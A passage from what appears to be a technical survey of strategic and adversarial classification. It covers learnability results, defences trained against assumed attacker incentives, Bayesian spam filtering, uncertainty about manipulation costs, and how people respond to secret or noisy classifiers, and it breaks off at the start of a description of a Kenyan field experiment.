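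Learning a classifier can also be harder when people are self-interested than when they are hostile. Sundaram and colleagues construct sets of classifiers whose ordinary and adversarial VC dimensions are both 1 but whose strategic VC dimension is arbitrarily large. The strategic dimension can be larger because some people want an answer more strongly than others and will go further to get it, so the classifiers can produce more combinations of final answers.

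Strategic behavior can also make it harder to compute a good classifier. Suppose some linear classifier makes no errors after people respond. A computer can find one efficiently if a given change is equally burdensome for everyone and every truly negative person wants the positive answer at least as much as any truly positive person does. This covers both the hostile case and the case where everyone wants acceptance equally. With arbitrary preferences, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists.

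These results assume that the training data include each person's preference as well as their features and true class. A lender can assume that applicants want loans, but it would rarely know how much each applicant wants one.

### A simple problem that becomes unlearnable

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that even small movements can make learning impossible, including when the classifiers are simple and everyone can move equally far. It constructs a set of classifiers on the real line with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes unlearnable when every point may move up to a fixed distance, however small that distance is.

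A finite version shows how this happens. Choose a number $n$ and give each subset $S$ of $\{1,\dots,n\}$ its own classifier. The subset also gets its own small offset, $x_S$, whose $j$-th decimal digit is 1 if $j$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier for $S$ accepts only the points $i+x_S$ for each $i$ in $S$ and rejects everything else. For $n=2$, there are four classifiers:

| Subset $S$ | Offset | Points accepted | 1.333 after moving | 2.333 after moving |
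|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| {1} | 0.10 | 1.10 | Accepted | Rejected |
| {2} | 0.01 | 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| {1, 2} | 0.11 | 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

Without movement, the VC dimension is 1. Different subsets have different offsets, so no two classifiers accept the same point. Producing every combination of answers on two points would require one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, but then both classifiers would accept the first point.

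Now suppose every point can move by up to 1/3. The last two columns show what happens to the points $1\tfrac13$ and $2\tfrac13$. Offsets are at most about 0.11, so a point at $i+\tfrac13$ can always reach $i+x_S$, while accepted points near other whole numbers are more than 1/3 away. The classifier for $S$ therefore ends up accepting $i+\tfrac13$ exactly when $i$ is in $S$. Since every subset has a classifier, the classifiers can produce every combination of answers on all $n$ points, and the VC dimension rises from 1 to $n$.

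A learner therefore cannot infer the true classes of the remaining points from those it has seen. If $n$ is a million and the learner has seen a thousand, it can only guess the others. Filmus and colleagues place copies of this construction side by side along the line, for every value of $n$ and at many scales. The combined set still has a VC dimension of 1 without movement, but its VC dimension is infinite once points can move any positive distance, however small.

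An earlier construction for an adversarial setting encoded subsets the same way, but it ruled out only learners that must choose a classifier from the given set. Here, choosing one from outside the set wouldn't help, because the examples don't contain the information the learner needs.

### Conditions that restore learnability

The example is artificial, since no lender would accept scores of exactly 1.11 and 2.11 and nothing between them. It also depends on each point being able to reach infinitely many others. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each point can reach at most $k$ others, any set of classifiers that is learnable without manipulation stays learnable with it. The VC dimension rises from $d$ to roughly $d\log k$ at most. The paper also shows that the factor of $\log k$, which is about 10 for $k=1{,}000$, is unavoidable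 in some cases.

This suits a loan applicant who can take a few specific actions, such as opening a credit card or changing jobs. It doesn't help with continuous features, where even a tiny budget lets a person reach infinitely many points. For those, Filmus and colleagues give a different condition: one fixed formula must describe all the classifiers, which may differ only in the values of a fixed number of parameters, and another must describe which points each person can reach. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and phrases such as "there is a number such that". Fixed-size neural networks with common activation functions meet the condition, as do the usual ways of measuring distance.

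The proof works because manipulation keeps the classifiers within this family. A person gets the positive answer if there is a reachable point that the classifier accepts. Joining the formulas for reachability and acceptance with "there is" gives another formula of the same kind, with the same number of parameters. On a line, any such formula picks out a finite number of points and intervals, and a known theorem limits how many combinations of answers the whole family can produce. This limit doesn't apply to the unlearnable example, because no single formula of this kind can describe its classifiers for every $n$.

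The condition excludes rules with endlessly repeating patterns, such as one that lets people move to any point where a sine wave is close to zero. Filmus and colleagues show that this exclusion is necessary. If the formulas can also define the set of whole numbers, they can describe a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes unlearnable.

For an engineer, the guarantee is mostly a reassurance in principle. The general theorem leaves a constant in the required number of examples unspecified. When the formulas use only polynomials and comparisons, with no "there is", an explicit limit on the VC dimension is proportional to

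$$m^2\,s\,\log D$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $s$ the number of features and $D$ a measure of the formulas' complexity. A network with ten features and two hidden layers of 128 units has about 18,000 parameters, so $m^2s$ alone is over 3 billion. The true requirement may be far smaller, because this is only an upper limit.

The theorems cover binary classification where everyone wants the positive class. The same reasoning should extend to image classifiers and utility matrices, since an opponent's success there also depends on whether there exists a change within the budget that produces a target class. Filmus and colleagues don't treat that case, and they leave open how to model the choice among several reachable points.

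### When the change is real

All these results assume that manipulation leaves the true class unchanged. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies people who actually become qualified, for example by paying off debts. Learning can then be much easier. Suppose applicants with scores of at least 0.5 repay, and anyone can truly raise their score by up to 0.2. Any published threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 then makes no errors, because everyone who moves up to it becomes able to repay and every qualified applicant can reach it. If the changes are only cosmetic, 0.7 is the only threshold that makes no errors.

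The lender can therefore reach zero error from a finite sample, which ordinary learning can't guarantee. To do this, the lender sets the threshold at the lowest score among past borrowers who repaid. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this works when the sample includes at least one borrower who scored between 0.5 and 0.7. A sample of 21 past borrowers has at least a 99% chance of including one.

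Real change can also make learning harder. Suppose every score from 0.5 to 1 is qualified except one unknown score above 0.75, and only people below 0.75 can move. No finite sample is likely to reveal the bad score. If the lender accepts a range that includes it, people may move there and become unqualified. If the lender avoids the range, it rejects qualified people who can't move. Attias and colleagues proved that the expected error is at least 1/16 however much data the lender has, even though the strategic VC dimension is at most 4. The proof assumes that people who can move to several acceptable scores choose the worst one for the lender.

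### Learning while people respond

A lender often has to learn from applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to its current rule. Theorists judge a learner in this online setting by how many mistakes it makes on the worst possible sequence of applicants. Let $L$ be the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes when nobody manipulates and some available classifier is always right.

Cohen and colleagues found that a learner makes on the order of $L\log k$ mistakes if it sees people's original features before choosing a classifier, but on the order of $Lk$ if it sees only the altered features afterwards. With $L=10$ and $k=1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, that is about 100 mistakes compared with 10,000.

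The lower limit behind the second figure applied only to learners that don't randomise, and randomising was known to avoid it in one example. Hutton and colleagues proved that randomising doesn't help once the number of people exceeds roughly $Lk^2$, though it can help with fewer people. Their algorithm occasionally accepts everyone, which removes any reason to manipulate and so reveals people's true features.

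They also improved the guarantee for the more realistic case in which no available classifier is always right. This guarantee limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best single classifier. With 10,000 people and 1,000 classifiers, and again ignoring constants, the previous guarantee allowed about 2,000 extra mistakes and the new one allows about 260, as few as in ordinary online learning. The learner must be allowed to use rules from outside the given set, such as accepting everyone. Accepting everyone may be too expensive for a lender, and it stops manipulation only if everyone wants the same answer.

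Hutton and colleagues assume that the learner knows which changes each person can make. They cite an earlier proof that without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of available classifiers. Cohen and colleagues consider a learner that has only a list of possible descriptions of who can reach what. Among the pairs of description and classifier that fit the data, their method chooses the one whose description allows the fewest moves on average. Fitting the data isn't enough, because a description that lets people reach a great many points will fit almost any observed move. If the true description is on the list and some classifier is always right, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a fixed number of examples.

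## When the assumed incentives are wrong

The last result of Cohen and colleagues holds only if the true description of what people can do is on the learner's list. Strategic training similarly depends on the opponent's true utility being in the incentive set. Ehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that once a defender commits to a set, every guarantee applies only to that set. A more precise set can improve accuracy, but it increases the risk of misspecification, a mismatch between the incentives assumed in training and the opponent's actual incentives.

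An opponent may want an error that no matrix in the set rewards, such as a dog classified as a truck when the defender expected only confusions between animals. It may also want a combination of errors that no single matrix rewards. In the earlier example of 100 dog pictures, a defender who expects a single target prepares for at most 30 errors, but an opponent who accepts any wrong animal causes 55.

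Listing too many errors is usually safer than listing too few, because the defender loses some accuracy but still defends against every error that someone wants to cause. The lender with the raised threshold is an exception, because it counts on qualified applicants to correct the classifier's mistakes.

### Training on one target and meeting another

Ehrenberg and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against an opponent with one target for each true class, then tested them against the most damaging of the other one-target opponents. They did this for randomly chosen opponents and for the ones that adversarial training handled best and worst. The networks beat adversarial training in every case when they faced the opponent they were trained against, but did worse than adversarial training when they faced the most damaging alternative.

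The defender can hedge by mixing other opponents into training. Each batch uses a random one-target utility with some probability, called the mixing rate, and the assumed utility otherwise. At a mixing rate of 1, the defender ignores the assumed utility and trains the classifier for the average one-target opponent.

Mixing gave the networks partial protection when the assumed incentives were wrong. Protection increased with the mixing rate, but even at a rate of 1, the networks did worse than an adversarially trained one against the worst one-target opponent. When the assumed incentives were right, raising the rate reduced the networks' advantage over adversarial training, though some of it remained at a rate of 0.8, even against the hardest opponent.

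This is probably because the average opponent does much less damage than the worst one. When targets are random, only about a ninth of the attacks on cat pictures aim at "dog", the same share as aim at "truck". The worst opponent will choose whichever target does the most damage, and for cats that is probably "dog". Adversarial training concentrates on such errors automatically, because its attacks move towards whichever error is easiest to cause.

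Testing against the worst of all one-target opponents is severe, because a defender who is wrong about the exact targets may still be right about their general kind. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore also tested the network trained on the easiest opponent against the worst opponent that wanted only cross-category errors. The gap with adversarial training closed quickly as the mixing rate rose, and at a rate of about 0.7 strategic training moved slightly ahead. They tested the network trained on the hardest opponent against the worst opponent that wanted only within-category errors. There the effect of misspecification disappeared, probably because the assumed opponent was about as bad as any of that kind.

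Another hedge is to change what the simulated opponent does when it can't reach its targets. In an experiment with two targets per class, the opponent tried the more valuable one first. In one version, it switched to an any-error attack if it could reach neither. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy in per cent when the more valuable target was also the easier one.

| Training | Two-target opponent | Any-error opponent | Clean images |
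|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 63.1 | 30.4 | 73.7 |
| Strategic with fallback | 62.1 | 43.2 | 82.4 |
| Adversarial | 60.8 | 47.9 | 81.7 |

The fallback lowered accuracy by one point against the expected opponent but recovered almost 13 points against an opponent that seeks any error. It also raised clean accuracy by nearly nine points, possibly because failed targeted attacks no longer revealed the true class. For a defender who is unsure of the opponent's goals, the fallback looks better than mixing in random targets, although no test has compared the two directly.

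### An opponent who knows the defence

An opponent who learns which errors a classifier wasn't trained to resist can target them. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated this for VGG on CIFAR-10. They trained one network to resist only cross-category errors and attacked it to cause within-category errors, then did the reverse with a second network. The table compares each with an adversarially trained network facing the same attacks.

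| Undefended errors | Training | One target, average | One target, worst | All undefended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within categories | Strategic | 43.6 | 32.2 | 23.8 |
| Within categories | Adversarial | 58.3 | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| Across categories | Strategic | 52.3 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Across categories | Adversarial | 61.2 | 58.5 | 56.8 |

When the opponent can use every undefended target, the network that defends only across categories loses 22.6 points compared with adversarial training, and the network that defends only within categories loses 8.3 points.

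Part of the asymmetry arises because within-category errors are easier to cause than cross-category ones. A defender who does not guard against them leaves the network exposed where it is weakest.

Training against attacks that confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also protects against attacks that confuse dissimilar ones, such as cats and trucks, better than the reverse. To tell cats from dogs under attack, a network needs robust features such as the shape of the head, which also distinguish a cat from a truck. Legs and wheels separate animals from vehicles but don't help to tell a cat from a dog. Ehrenberg and colleagues also suggest that the directions of different attacks overlap, so that defending against some targets gives partial protection against others.

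As a result, a defender who expects either a purely within-category or a purely cross-category opponent, but doesn't know which, may do better to train against the within-category one than to train adversarially, against any error. The network trained against within-category attacks had 50.9% accuracy against those attacks and 48.5% against cross-category ones, so its worst case was slightly better than the adversarially trained network's 46.4%. This advantage disappears if the opponent mixes the two kinds of attack. The worst one-target opponent, free to choose from all classes, reduced the within-category network's accuracy to 43.7%, compared with about 51% for the adversarially trained network.

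#### Are the risks manageable?

Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that the risks of misspecification are reasonable and often manageable. Under within-category attack, the cross-category defence classifies 23.8% of images correctly, a considerable improvement on the 0.1% for an ordinarily trained VGG. But the more relevant comparison is with adversarial training, which reaches 46.4% under the same attacks. That 22.6-point loss is also much larger than the 13.0 points that the cross-category defence gains when its assumption is right.

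Their judgement fits the within-category defence better than the cross-category one. On CIFAR-10, the within-category defence lowered accuracy against the any-error opponent by 4.8 to 9.7 points compared with adversarial training, depending on the network, while the cross-category defence lowered it by 12.1 to 20.2 points. On road signs, the within-category defence beat adversarial training against the same opponent, by 3.2 points with VGG and 7.8 with ResNet18. Most of the ResNet18 lead came from a difference in batch size, and it shrank to 1.0 point when the batch sizes were equal.

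The any-error attack again missed some errors, since it left the cross-category defence with an accuracy of 25.0%, while within-category attacks alone reduced it to 23.8%. The test of the informed opponent covers only one network and one dataset. Ehrenberg and colleagues call for much more investigation of possible failures before anyone deploys such models.

### Learning incentives from past attacks

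A defender with records of earlier attacks may be able to infer the opponent's goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to reconstruct utility matrices from simulated attacks on ResNet18, using random opponents with one, two or three targets per class.

The simpler of their two methods assumes that the opponent's target is the class the classifier assigns to the attacked image. If the classifier mostly labels attacked images of dogs as cats, the opponent presumably wants dogs classified as cats. The other method uses the attack vector, the exact change to each pixel. It simulates an attack on the original image towards each class and picks the class whose simulated change is closest to the actual change.

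On an ordinarily trained network, both methods recovered the whole matrix, because nearly every attack succeeds and so reveals its target. An adversarially trained network blocks many attacks, and some of its wrong answers would occur even without an attack. The table shows the results for that network, in per cent.

| Targets per class | Attacks with target correctly inferred from the answer | Matrix entries recovered from answers | Matrix entries recovered from attack vectors |
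|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 85.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 100 |

When an opponent has more targets, the answers identify the target of a single attack more reliably but recover less of the matrix. An opponent with three targets usually finds one that is easy to reach, so more attacks succeed and reveal their targets. But these attacks concentrate on the easy targets, so the hard ones seldom appear in the data. With ten classes and three targets each, 76.7% is 23 of the 30 entries.

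The seven missing entries matter because the defender will retrain the classifier. Once the easy targets are well defended, the opponent has more reason to attack the others, and the new classifier may be worse than the old one at resisting those attacks. Past attacks show what the opponent chose against the old classifier, which may be only part of what the opponent wants.

A defender would also learn less from real attacks than from these simulations. The attack-vector method needs the original image, but a defender usually receives only the altered one. It also works best when the defender's simulation closely resembles the attacker's search, as it did here. Both methods need the true class of each attacked input, which a person may have to supply. In the simulations, the data came from one opponent at a time, and the defender knew which inputs that opponent had attacked.

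Finally, the researchers gave both methods the number of targets per class. Without that number, the defender has to decide how often an error must occur before it counts as a goal. If the opponent has three targets per class and the defender assumes one, the reconstructed matrix will leave out at least two-thirds of the targets. A cautious defender would use the records only to add errors to the incentive set.

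### Putting probabilities on the attacker's goals

Instead of listing possible utilities, the defender can put probabilities on them, as Rios Insua and colleagues recommend. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, worked the idea out for spam filters:

1. Choose probability distributions for the spammer's gain from each outcome, the cost of changing a message, and the spammer's own estimate of the chance that the filter will block it.
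2. Draw one spammer at random from these distributions and compute how that spammer would alter a given message.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of simulated spammers who turn message $x$ into $x'$ estimates the probability of that change, $P(x\to x')$.
4. When a message $x'$ arrives, consider every original that could have led to it, and choose the answer with the highest expected utility for the filter.

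If all errors are equally bad, the filter should block $x'$ when

$$P(\text{spam})\sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$$

Suppose that out of every 10,000 messages, 10 are legitimate and contain the words "cheap", "pills" and "meeting", 2 are spam that contained all three words from the start, and 30 are spam with only "cheap" and "pills". A filter that ignores manipulation delivers a message with all three words, because 10 such messages are legitimate and only 2 are spam. If the defender is certain that every spammer will add "meeting" to the other 30, the expected spam count rises to 32 and the filter blocks the message. If the defender expects 20% of spammers to add the word, the count is 8 and the filter delivers the message. At 40%, the count is 14 and the filter blocks it.

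The hardest part to model is the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. It depends on what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's owner believes about spammers, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information, and there they use a distribution that favours no particular belief.

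Rios Insua and colleagues tested the Bayesian filter on 4,601 emails, with a simulated spammer who could add one word. They report that the attack lowered an ordinary filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, while the Bayesian filter scored 91.9% under attack. As in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the attack partly helped the filter that anticipated it.

Naveiro and colleagues also compared their Bayesian filter with one that treated the spammer's beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved nearly as assumed, the two did about equally well, and giving the Bayesian filter too much uncertainty made it worse. When the spammer's beliefs differed greatly from the assumption, the other filter lost accuracy, while the Bayesian one stayed above 87% in every test. Allowing for uncertainty helped, but the tests varied only the spammer's beliefs about getting caught. The spammer's goal was always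 to have spam delivered, as the filter assumed.

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the method to several classes in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*. The defender gives each error a random utility between 0 and 1 and can discard draws that contradict a known ranking. They sorted programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless files, and let the attacker change one of 76 features. Attacks reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 68% to 52%, while the Bayesian classifier was 66% accurate under attack. However, the distributions were centred on the attacker's true values, so this result also provides little evidence about misspecification.

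Their version for neural networks trains on simulated attacks, as strategic training does. But the simulated attacker tries to cause any error, and the uncertainty is about how it searches and what it knows about the model, not about its goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that strategic training could minimise the average loss over a distribution of utility matrices instead of the worst-case loss. Mixing random opponents into training is a crude way to do this.

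A probability distribution over incentives still requires assumptions. Naveiro and colleagues fix the spammer's gain from legitimate messages at zero, so their filter gives no weight to an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked. Giving an error zero probability has the same effect as using an incentive set in which no matrix rewards that error. Unlikely errors get some weight, but the classifier may still handle them badly because the method optimizes average performance.

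### When the cost of manipulation is unknown

In strategic classification, the defender often knows what people want but not how much it costs them to get it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show why even a close estimate of that cost may not be enough. Suppose half of loan applicants have a score of 0.49 and won't repay, and the other half have a score of 0.51 and will. If everyone can raise their score by 0.20, a threshold of 0.70 makes no errors, because qualified applicants can reach 0.71 and the others only 0.69. If everyone can raise it by 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors for the same reason.

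A lender accepts everyone if it sets the threshold at 0.70 when applicants can move by 0.25, and rejects everyone if it sets the threshold at 0.75 when they can move by only 0.20. Half the decisions are wrong in either case. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that for any two different cost matrices, however similar, there is a distribution of applicants for which each cost has a perfect linear classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one cost can be wrong half the time under the other.

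The damage is smaller when scores are spread out, but it can still be large. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two means are two units apart. A lender who knows how far people can move has an error rate of 2.3%. Misjudging that distance by half a unit raises the error rate to 8.0%, and misjudging it by one unit raises it to 25.0%.

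Such mistakes are easiest to make for features that cost little to change. If acceptance is worth $100 and each unit of change costs $50, people can move by 2 units, and a $1 error in the assumed cost hardly alters that distance. But if the assumed cost is $2 per unit and the true cost is $1, people can move by 100 units instead of the expected 50.

Assuming the lowest plausible cost isn't safe either, as the lending example with evenly spread scores showed. If people can move by between 0.1 and 0.3, preparing for 0.3 requires a threshold of 0.8, but the error is then 0.2 if they can move by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 limits the error to 0.1 across the range.

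Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's minimax method looks for this kind of compromise among linear classifiers, given a range for the cost of changing each feature. The search is manageable because, for a given linear classifier, the costs affect the loss only through one number, the most that a person can raise their score. The algorithm can therefore look for the worst value of that number instead of searching over combinations of costs for all the features.

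With high probability, the worst-case error is at most the lowest achievable worst-case surrogate loss, plus terms that shrink with more training steps and data. The bound is useful only if some classifier does well across the whole range. In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, every threshold is wrong half the time for at least one of the two movements, 0.20 or 0.25. The bound guarantees nothing if the true cost is outside the range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually under suitable conditions, but they leave this open.

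The classifier itself may also push costs outside the range. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

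Their method chooses this year's classifier by considering both its performance now and the worst costs it might lead to next year. In simulations based partly on admissions data, it gave up some accuracy in the first year but had a lower total loss over both years. Part of the improvement came from changing applicants' costs so that manipulation became harder. The method assumes that the college knows this year's costs exactly and will know next year's before it chooses again.

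### What each approach needs to know

| Approach | What the defender must supply | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive set (Ehrenberg and colleagues) | Every error that a possible opponent might want, and an attack budget | A low worst-case error within the set, without proof for neural networks |
| Bayesian (Naveiro and colleagues) | Probabilities for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs | The best expected result if the probabilities are right |
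| Range of costs (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld) | A range for each feature's cost, and roughly what acceptance is worth | A proven limit on the worst-case error of a linear classifier within the range |

The Bayesian approach needs the most information and can make good use of it. For example, a bank that has seen thousands of frauds may be able to estimate how often each kind occurs. The other two need only limits, which are easier to defend when data are scarce, but both approaches give an unlikely opponent as much influence as a likely one.

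Some methods combine probabilities with bounds on the attacker's utilities. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models several types of attacker and allows for limited knowledge of their utilities, but requires bounds on them. According to the paper, these bounds are often easy to find because they represent the most damage a detected or undetected attack can do.

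All three approaches also need training data that nobody has manipulated. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) lists this assumption for Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method, and Naveiro and colleagues state it for theirs. A lender whose past applicants already knew how to raise their scores doesn't have such data.

### Choosing an incentive set

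A defender could choose an incentive set as follows:

1. Start with every possible error and remove one only for a specific reason, such as a marketplace's rule that only sellers can edit their listings.
2. Run targeted attacks on an adversarially trained model to find out which errors are easy to cause. Require the strongest evidence before removing these.
3. Train one model against the reduced set and another against any error. Test both on opponents within the set, on opponents who want only the removed errors, and on clean inputs.
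4. Estimate the share of attacks that will aim at the removed errors, and compare it with the break-even share below.
5. After deployment, look for attacks that cause the removed errors. If they appear, put those errors back and retrain.

Let $G$ be the accuracy that strategic training gains over adversarial training on attacks it expected, $L$ the accuracy it loses on attacks it didn't expect, and $q$ the share of attacks that are unexpected. On attacked inputs, adversarial training is better when $qL>(1-q)G$, which means

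$$q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

For VGG on CIFAR-10, the results of Ehrenberg and colleagues give these break-even shares:

| Errors defended | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across categories only | 69.8 − 56.8 = 13.0 | 46.4 − 23.8 = 22.6 | 37% |
| Within categories only | 50.9 − 46.4 = 4.5 | 56.8 − 48.5 = 8.3 | 35% |

The possible gains and losses are much larger for the cross-category defence, but the break-even shares are almost the same. These shares depend on how far we trust the measurements. If half of the 13-point gain came from clues that the simulated attacks left in the images, the first share would fall to 22%. If the unexpected opponents wanted any error, not just within-category ones, the loss would be 14.3 points and the same share would rise to 48%.

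The share is a percentage of attacks, not attackers, and attackers who succeed are likely to try again. Suppose 20% of attackers want an error that the classifier isn't defended against, and each makes three times as many attempts as the other attackers because more of those attempts succeed. This group then accounts for 43% of attacks, which is enough to make adversarial training the better choice.

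Clean inputs can change the answer. If $C$ is the clean accuracy gained by strategic training, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $w$ the cost of an error on an attacked input relative to one on a clean input, the break-even share becomes

$$\frac{G+C\,\dfrac{1-p}{p\,w}}{G+L}$$

The cross-category defence raised VGG's clean accuracy by 12.6 points. If all errors are equally harmful, it therefore beats adversarial training when fewer than about 36% of inputs are attacks, even if every attack is unexpected. But ordinary training beats both when fewer than about 11% are attacks, even if every attack is expected. As in the calculation by Raff and colleagues, more harmful attacks justify robust training at lower attack rates. If 1% of inputs are attacks and an error on one does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the cross-category defence and adversarial training break even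 when 72% of attacks are unexpected. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, they break even at 40%.

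## Whether opponents respond as the models assume

A defender who specifies the opponent's utility correctly can still predict the wrong response. The models assume that the opponent computes its best response exactly, knows the classifier and acts alone, but people often do none of these things.

### People who don't respond exactly

When a lender accepts every score above a threshold, an applicant who best-responds either moves exactly to the threshold or stays put. Scores should therefore pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real scores rarely look like this. In American credit data from 2003, when a cutoff of 620 was common for prime-rate loans, scores were spread smoothly from 300 to 850. This is weak evidence, because lenders may use different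 cutoffs and look at more than the score. But there is similar evidence from Yelp, which rounds a restaurant's rating to the nearest half star and so gives owners a reason to post fake reviews. Researchers found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.

Pile-ups do appear when someone has full knowledge and full control. Teachers in New York used to raise students' exam scores to just above the cutoff while grading. The pile-up disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely ended this practice, although students still had good reason to reach the cutoff.

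Assuming that costs vary from person to person doesn't fix the model, because it changes who moves but not where they move to. If the model instead assumes that people only roughly maximise their utility, they can overshoot the threshold but never stop short of it, although some real people do stop short.

#### Why a few honest people upset retraining

Many firms deal with manipulation by retraining the classifier on recent data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call a classifier stable if it is already the best one for the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. For classifiers that apply a threshold to one feature, Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that a stable threshold exists if everyone best-responds, but not if any share of people, however small, never change their features.

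The lending example shows why. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, applicants at 0.5 or above will repay, and anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2. When everyone best-responded, a lender who kept retraining stopped at a threshold of 0.6. Suppose instead that 10% of applicants never change their scores. Once the threshold is above 0.5, everyone else who starts just below it moves up to it, so the only applicants left between 0.5 and the threshold are people who didn't change their scores and will repay. Judging by the current data, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would newly admit only these applicants.

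At first the lender gains more by raising the threshold to shut out the people gathered there. At about 0.595, the lender gains more by dropping the threshold back to 0.5, and the cycle starts again. With only 1% of honest applicants, this switch happens just below 0.6.

A lender who anticipates the responses avoids this cycle. When 10% of applicants are honest, a threshold of 0.7 has an error of only 0.02, all from honest people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. But Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, planning for exact best responses gives the highest threshold of any model in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the threshold falls. It therefore places the greatest burden on qualified people.

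#### Noisy responses

In an alternative model, each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with errors drawn from a normal distribution. Some people overshoot, some stop short, and others wrongly conclude that acceptance is out of reach.

A simplified version shows the effect on the lender. Suppose half the applicants think the threshold is 0.05 higher than it is, and the other half think it is 0.05 lower. If the lender sets it at 0.7, the first half aim for 0.75, which only those who start at 0.55 or above can reach. The second half aim for 0.65, and the lender rejects those who stop there. The error is 0.125, although it would be zero if everyone responded to the true threshold. The lender should therefore set a lower threshold, since any value from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the error to 0.075.

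When people's errors about the rule are normally distributed, a small change in the classifier changes their behaviour only slightly, and a stable classifier exists even when some people never move. In simulations, the best threshold fell as the noise increased. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating the noise by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is. The defender needs to study only people close enough to the boundary for crossing it to be worthwhile.

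### Hidden classifiers

Lenders usually keep their scoring formulas secret, so applicants have to guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens when people learn from the results of others, while the firm trains its classifier as if everyone knew it. They define the price of opacity as

$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

where $f$ is the classifier in use, $\hat f$ is the classifier people think is in use, and the second argument of $\mathrm{err}$ is the one they respond to. A positive price means that secrecy causes extra errors.

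A good guess can still be expensive. The table gives the lender's error when applicants misjudge the threshold by 0.01.

| True threshold | Applicants know it | They think it is 0.01 lower | They think it is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If the threshold is 0.7 and applicants believe it is 0.69, the real and believed thresholds give different results for only 1% of original scores. But every qualified applicant between 0.5 and 0.7 ends up just short of the real threshold, so the lender wrongly rejects a fifth of all applicants. If the threshold is 0.5 and applicants underestimate it by the same amount, the lender makes no errors, because everyone who falls short is unqualified. Secrecy can therefore hurt a lender who has already adjusted the threshold for manipulation, even though it can help a lender who hasn't.

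Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a classifier can change a person's result only from acceptance to rejection. The price of opacity, which is the error added by hiding the classifier, is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the classifier's error when it is public.

They also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to simulate responses to a classifier trained with Hardt and colleagues' method. When the simulated applicants knew the classifier, its accuracy was roughly 84%, about the same as an ordinary classifier's on unmanipulated data. When each applicant had to infer the classifier from a few other cases, accuracy was about 9 points lower. Even with 4,096 cases, it was about 4 points lower.

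The harm is greatest for people with few contacts. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to decide whose results each applicant could see. One applicant would have got her loan with her true features. All but one of her contacts had been refused, and her guess about the classifier was so inaccurate that the changes she made to her features led to her being refused too.

A firm that knew what people believed about its classifier could train against those beliefs and regain the usual guarantees. But when the classifier is secret, people have to guess how it works and the firm has to guess what they believe. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* reports that research without the assumption of full knowledge has been limited to linear classifiers and mostly small datasets, so little is known about neural networks that are kept secret.

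### A field experiment in Kenya

The best evidence on how people respond comes from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built a smartphone app modelled on those Kenyan lenders use to decide on small loans from a person's phone habits. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. The 1,557 participants in Nairobi let it record over 1,000 aspects of their phone use.

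The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, pay didn't depend on behaviour, so the app recorded people's normal habits.
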